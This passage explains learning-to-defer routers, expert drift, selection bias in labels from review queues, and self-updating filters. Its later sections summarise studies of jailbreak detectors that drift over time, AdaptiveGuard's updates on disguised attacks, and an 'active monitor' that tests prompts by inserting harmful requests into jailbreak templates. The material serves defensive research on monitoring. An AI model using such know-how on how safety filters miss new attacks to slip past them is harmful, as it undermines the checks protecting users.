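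P(the expert is right | x) ≥ P(the most likely label is right | x)

If the router gives its top label a 70% probability and a clerk labels 65% of such complaints correctly, the router should keep the complaint. If those figures are 85% and 95%, the router should pass the complaint to the clerk, even though it is more confident than in the first case.

The usual training method, which Mozannar and Sontag published in 2020, adds "defer" to the list of labels as one more output. For each training text, the developer needs the correct label and the expert's answer. The loss is

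−log q(correct label) − [expert is right] × log q(defer)

where q is the softmax over all the outputs and the bracket is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. Suppose the three labels have true probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for some kind of complaint, and the clerk is right 80% of the time. The loss is smallest when the outputs are in the proportions 0.7 : 0.2 : 0.1 : 0.8. Dividing by their sum of 1.8 gives 0.39, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.44. "Defer" is the largest, so the router passes the complaint on.

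The expert's accuracy may change too. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity (the share of healthy cases they recognised as healthy) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Clerks who suddenly receive 2,500 messages a day instead of 1,000 might also become less accurate, just when the router relies on them most.

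Mou and colleagues let the defer output depend on time. One version has a separate defer output for each time step. The other uses a recurrent network, which keeps a running memory of the sequence and also takes as input whether the expert's last observed answer was right. Their test on text used 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. They divided the tweets into blocks of ten in file order, so the ten time steps are positions in a block, not dates.

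The experts were synthetic. At each step, the expert had a fixed chance of being right, regardless of the tweet. The table shows the combined accuracy of the classifier and expert.

| | Expert steadily declines | Expert warms up, then tires | Expert improves with practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary learning to defer** | 90.7% | 91.1% | 93.0% |
| **Separate defer output per step** | 91.6% | 92.4% | 93.4% |
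| **Recurrent network** | 92.1% | 92.5% | 93.9% |

The recurrent network scored 0.9 to 1.4 points higher than the ordinary method. In a similar test on images, most of the gain came from learning how the expert's accuracy usually changes over a session. When Mou and colleagues withheld all feedback about the expert's answers, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the pattern seen in training.

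These results provide little evidence about temporal shift for a router, because Mou and colleagues assume that the classification task itself does not change. After drift, the router's estimate of its own accuracy may also be wrong, so it would compare the clerk's accuracy with an outdated figure. The complaint router would need recent estimates of both. The method also learns about the expert only from deferred texts, so a system that seldom defers may not detect that a tired expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check.

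### Labels that come back from the queue

The company can use the labels from these reviews to measure or retrain the router, but they cover only messages on which the router abstained. Suppose clerks review 1,000 such messages and find that the router would have mislabelled 400. It also mislabelled 450 of the 9,000 messages it answered, which nobody checked. An error rate estimated from the reviews would be 40%, while the rate over all 10,000 messages is 8.5%, and more than half of the errors are missing from the review data.

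A router retrained only on these labels would learn a lot about ambiguous complaints but nothing about the old router's confident errors. If the old router confidently sends complaints about medical debts to the wrong department, they never reach a clerk, so the new router will misroute them too. The labels also don't reflect how common each topic is. If credit reporting makes up 80% of messages but 40% of the queue, the new router will tend to predict it too rarely.

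Random audits of answered messages correct this if the operator weights each labelled message by 1 divided by its chance of being selected. Suppose clerks check all 1,000 abstained messages and a random 100 of the 9,000 answered ones. Each abstained message counts as 1 and each audited message counts as 90. If the clerks find 400 errors among the abstained messages and five in the audit, the five count as 450, and the estimated error rate is (400 + 450)/10,000, or 8.5%. With only 100 audited messages, this estimate could be off by about 4 points either way. The operator can use the same weights in retraining.

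*AURORA* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) describes two options for an Android malware detector that finds an app suspicious. It can withhold its verdict (rejecting), or it can send the app to an analyst and use the analyst's label in the next round of training (relabelling). *AURORA* cites an estimate that an average organisation can label about 80 samples a day, while one testing institute finds more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day. Developers therefore often label only a fixed number of the most suspicious apps per round, such as 50 or 200.

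As in the monthly malware tests described earlier, rejection did not always improve F1. A score that ranks errors badly withholds correct verdicts and wastes analysts' time on apps that do little to improve the detector. Herzog and colleagues add that an improvement after retraining does not prove that the right apps were labelled, since a good training method can make up for a poor selection.

The operator of the complaint router can test this by retraining one copy on 500 labels from the queue and another on 500 labels from random messages, then comparing both on a random sample from the next month. The copy trained on the queue may well do worse. An ambiguous complaint is worth reviewing because the router is likely to get it wrong, but its label may be of little help in sorting the next one.

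### Filters that update themselves

Developers have to update jailbreak filters often because attackers keep trying new methods. For *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the first month's data. When they didn't train it further, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

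They then retrained the detector every week on new prompts labelled by the previous week's detector, treating those labels as correct. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts.

| Weekly retraining | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|
| **None** | 98.0% |
| **All prompts, human labels** | 99.8% |
| **All prompts, the detector's own labels** | 99.8% |
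| **Most uncertain half, own labels** | 97.8% |
| **Most uncertain tenth, own labels** | 96.8% |
| **All prompts, own labels, after only one week of human labels** | 97.5% |

The detector's own labels worked as well as human ones, but only when it started with a full month of human labels and retrained on all the prompts. Retraining on only the most uncertain half, roughly what an escalation queue contains, eliminated the entire benefit. This comparison is imperfect because clerks would have labeled most of those prompts correctly, while the detector used its own guesses for the prompts it was least certain about. The difference between 97.8% and 98.0% is also well within the second figure's 2-point uncertainty.

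Piet and colleagues attribute the success of self-labelling to slow drift, which let each week's detector label the next week's prompts almost perfectly. The way they built the data may also have helped. They simulated about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by drawing from 76 known templates according to users' votes on a website, so many later prompts repeat earlier templates. They also assume that the correct label for a given prompt never changes. If complaints about medical debt moved to a new department, a router trained on its own labels would only assign them to the old one with more confidence.

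Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built *AdaptiveGuard*, a filter that updates only on prompts it flags as unfamiliar. They trained a small GPT-2 model to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones and used Mahalanobis distance to flag unusual prompts. Each flagged prompt triggers a small update that leaves most of the model's weights unchanged. They tested the flagging on 954 ordinary prompts and 1,050 harmful ones that they had disguised with ten known methods. It caught 95.5% of the disguised prompts, and 96.8% of its flags were correct.

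The filter then reached its best detection rate for a new method after a median of two updates, compared with four for LlamaGuard, a much larger filter. Its F1 on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%. But Yang and colleagues used only correctly flagged attacks, both in the updates and in the held-out prompts, so the results don't show how fast the filter learns attacks that it missed. The attacks also arrived in simulated waves, with no real dates.

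False positives would matter more in real use. The published precision and recall imply that the filter flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. If one prompt in 100 were an attack, the filter would flag about 95 attacks and 340 harmless prompts out of every 10,000. Updating the filter as if every flagged prompt were unsafe would train it to block ordinary users, so somebody would have to label the flagged prompts first. Yang and colleagues did not test this labeling step.

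A second source of labels can reveal errors that the filter makes confidently. Piet and colleagues built an "active monitor" that labels a prompt by its effects. When a prompt has produced a harmful response, the monitor separates the harmful request from the text around it, puts ten other harmful requests into the same text, and sends the resulting prompts to a test model. If the responses contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor labels the original prompt a jailbreak.

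At a false alarm rate of 1%, the monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful responses, fewer than the self-trained detector. But on two kinds of automatically generated attack that were absent from the training data, the monitor caught 51% and 79% of the successful prompts, compared with 10% and 14% for the detector. Piet and colleagues suggest using the monitor to flag possible new attacks for human analysts rather than to retrain the detector automatically.

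For a complaint router, the closest equivalent is the misdirected complaints that departments send back. These reveal errors among the answered complaints, including confident errors, without waiting for an audit. However, they are also a selected sample, so they cannot replace the audit.
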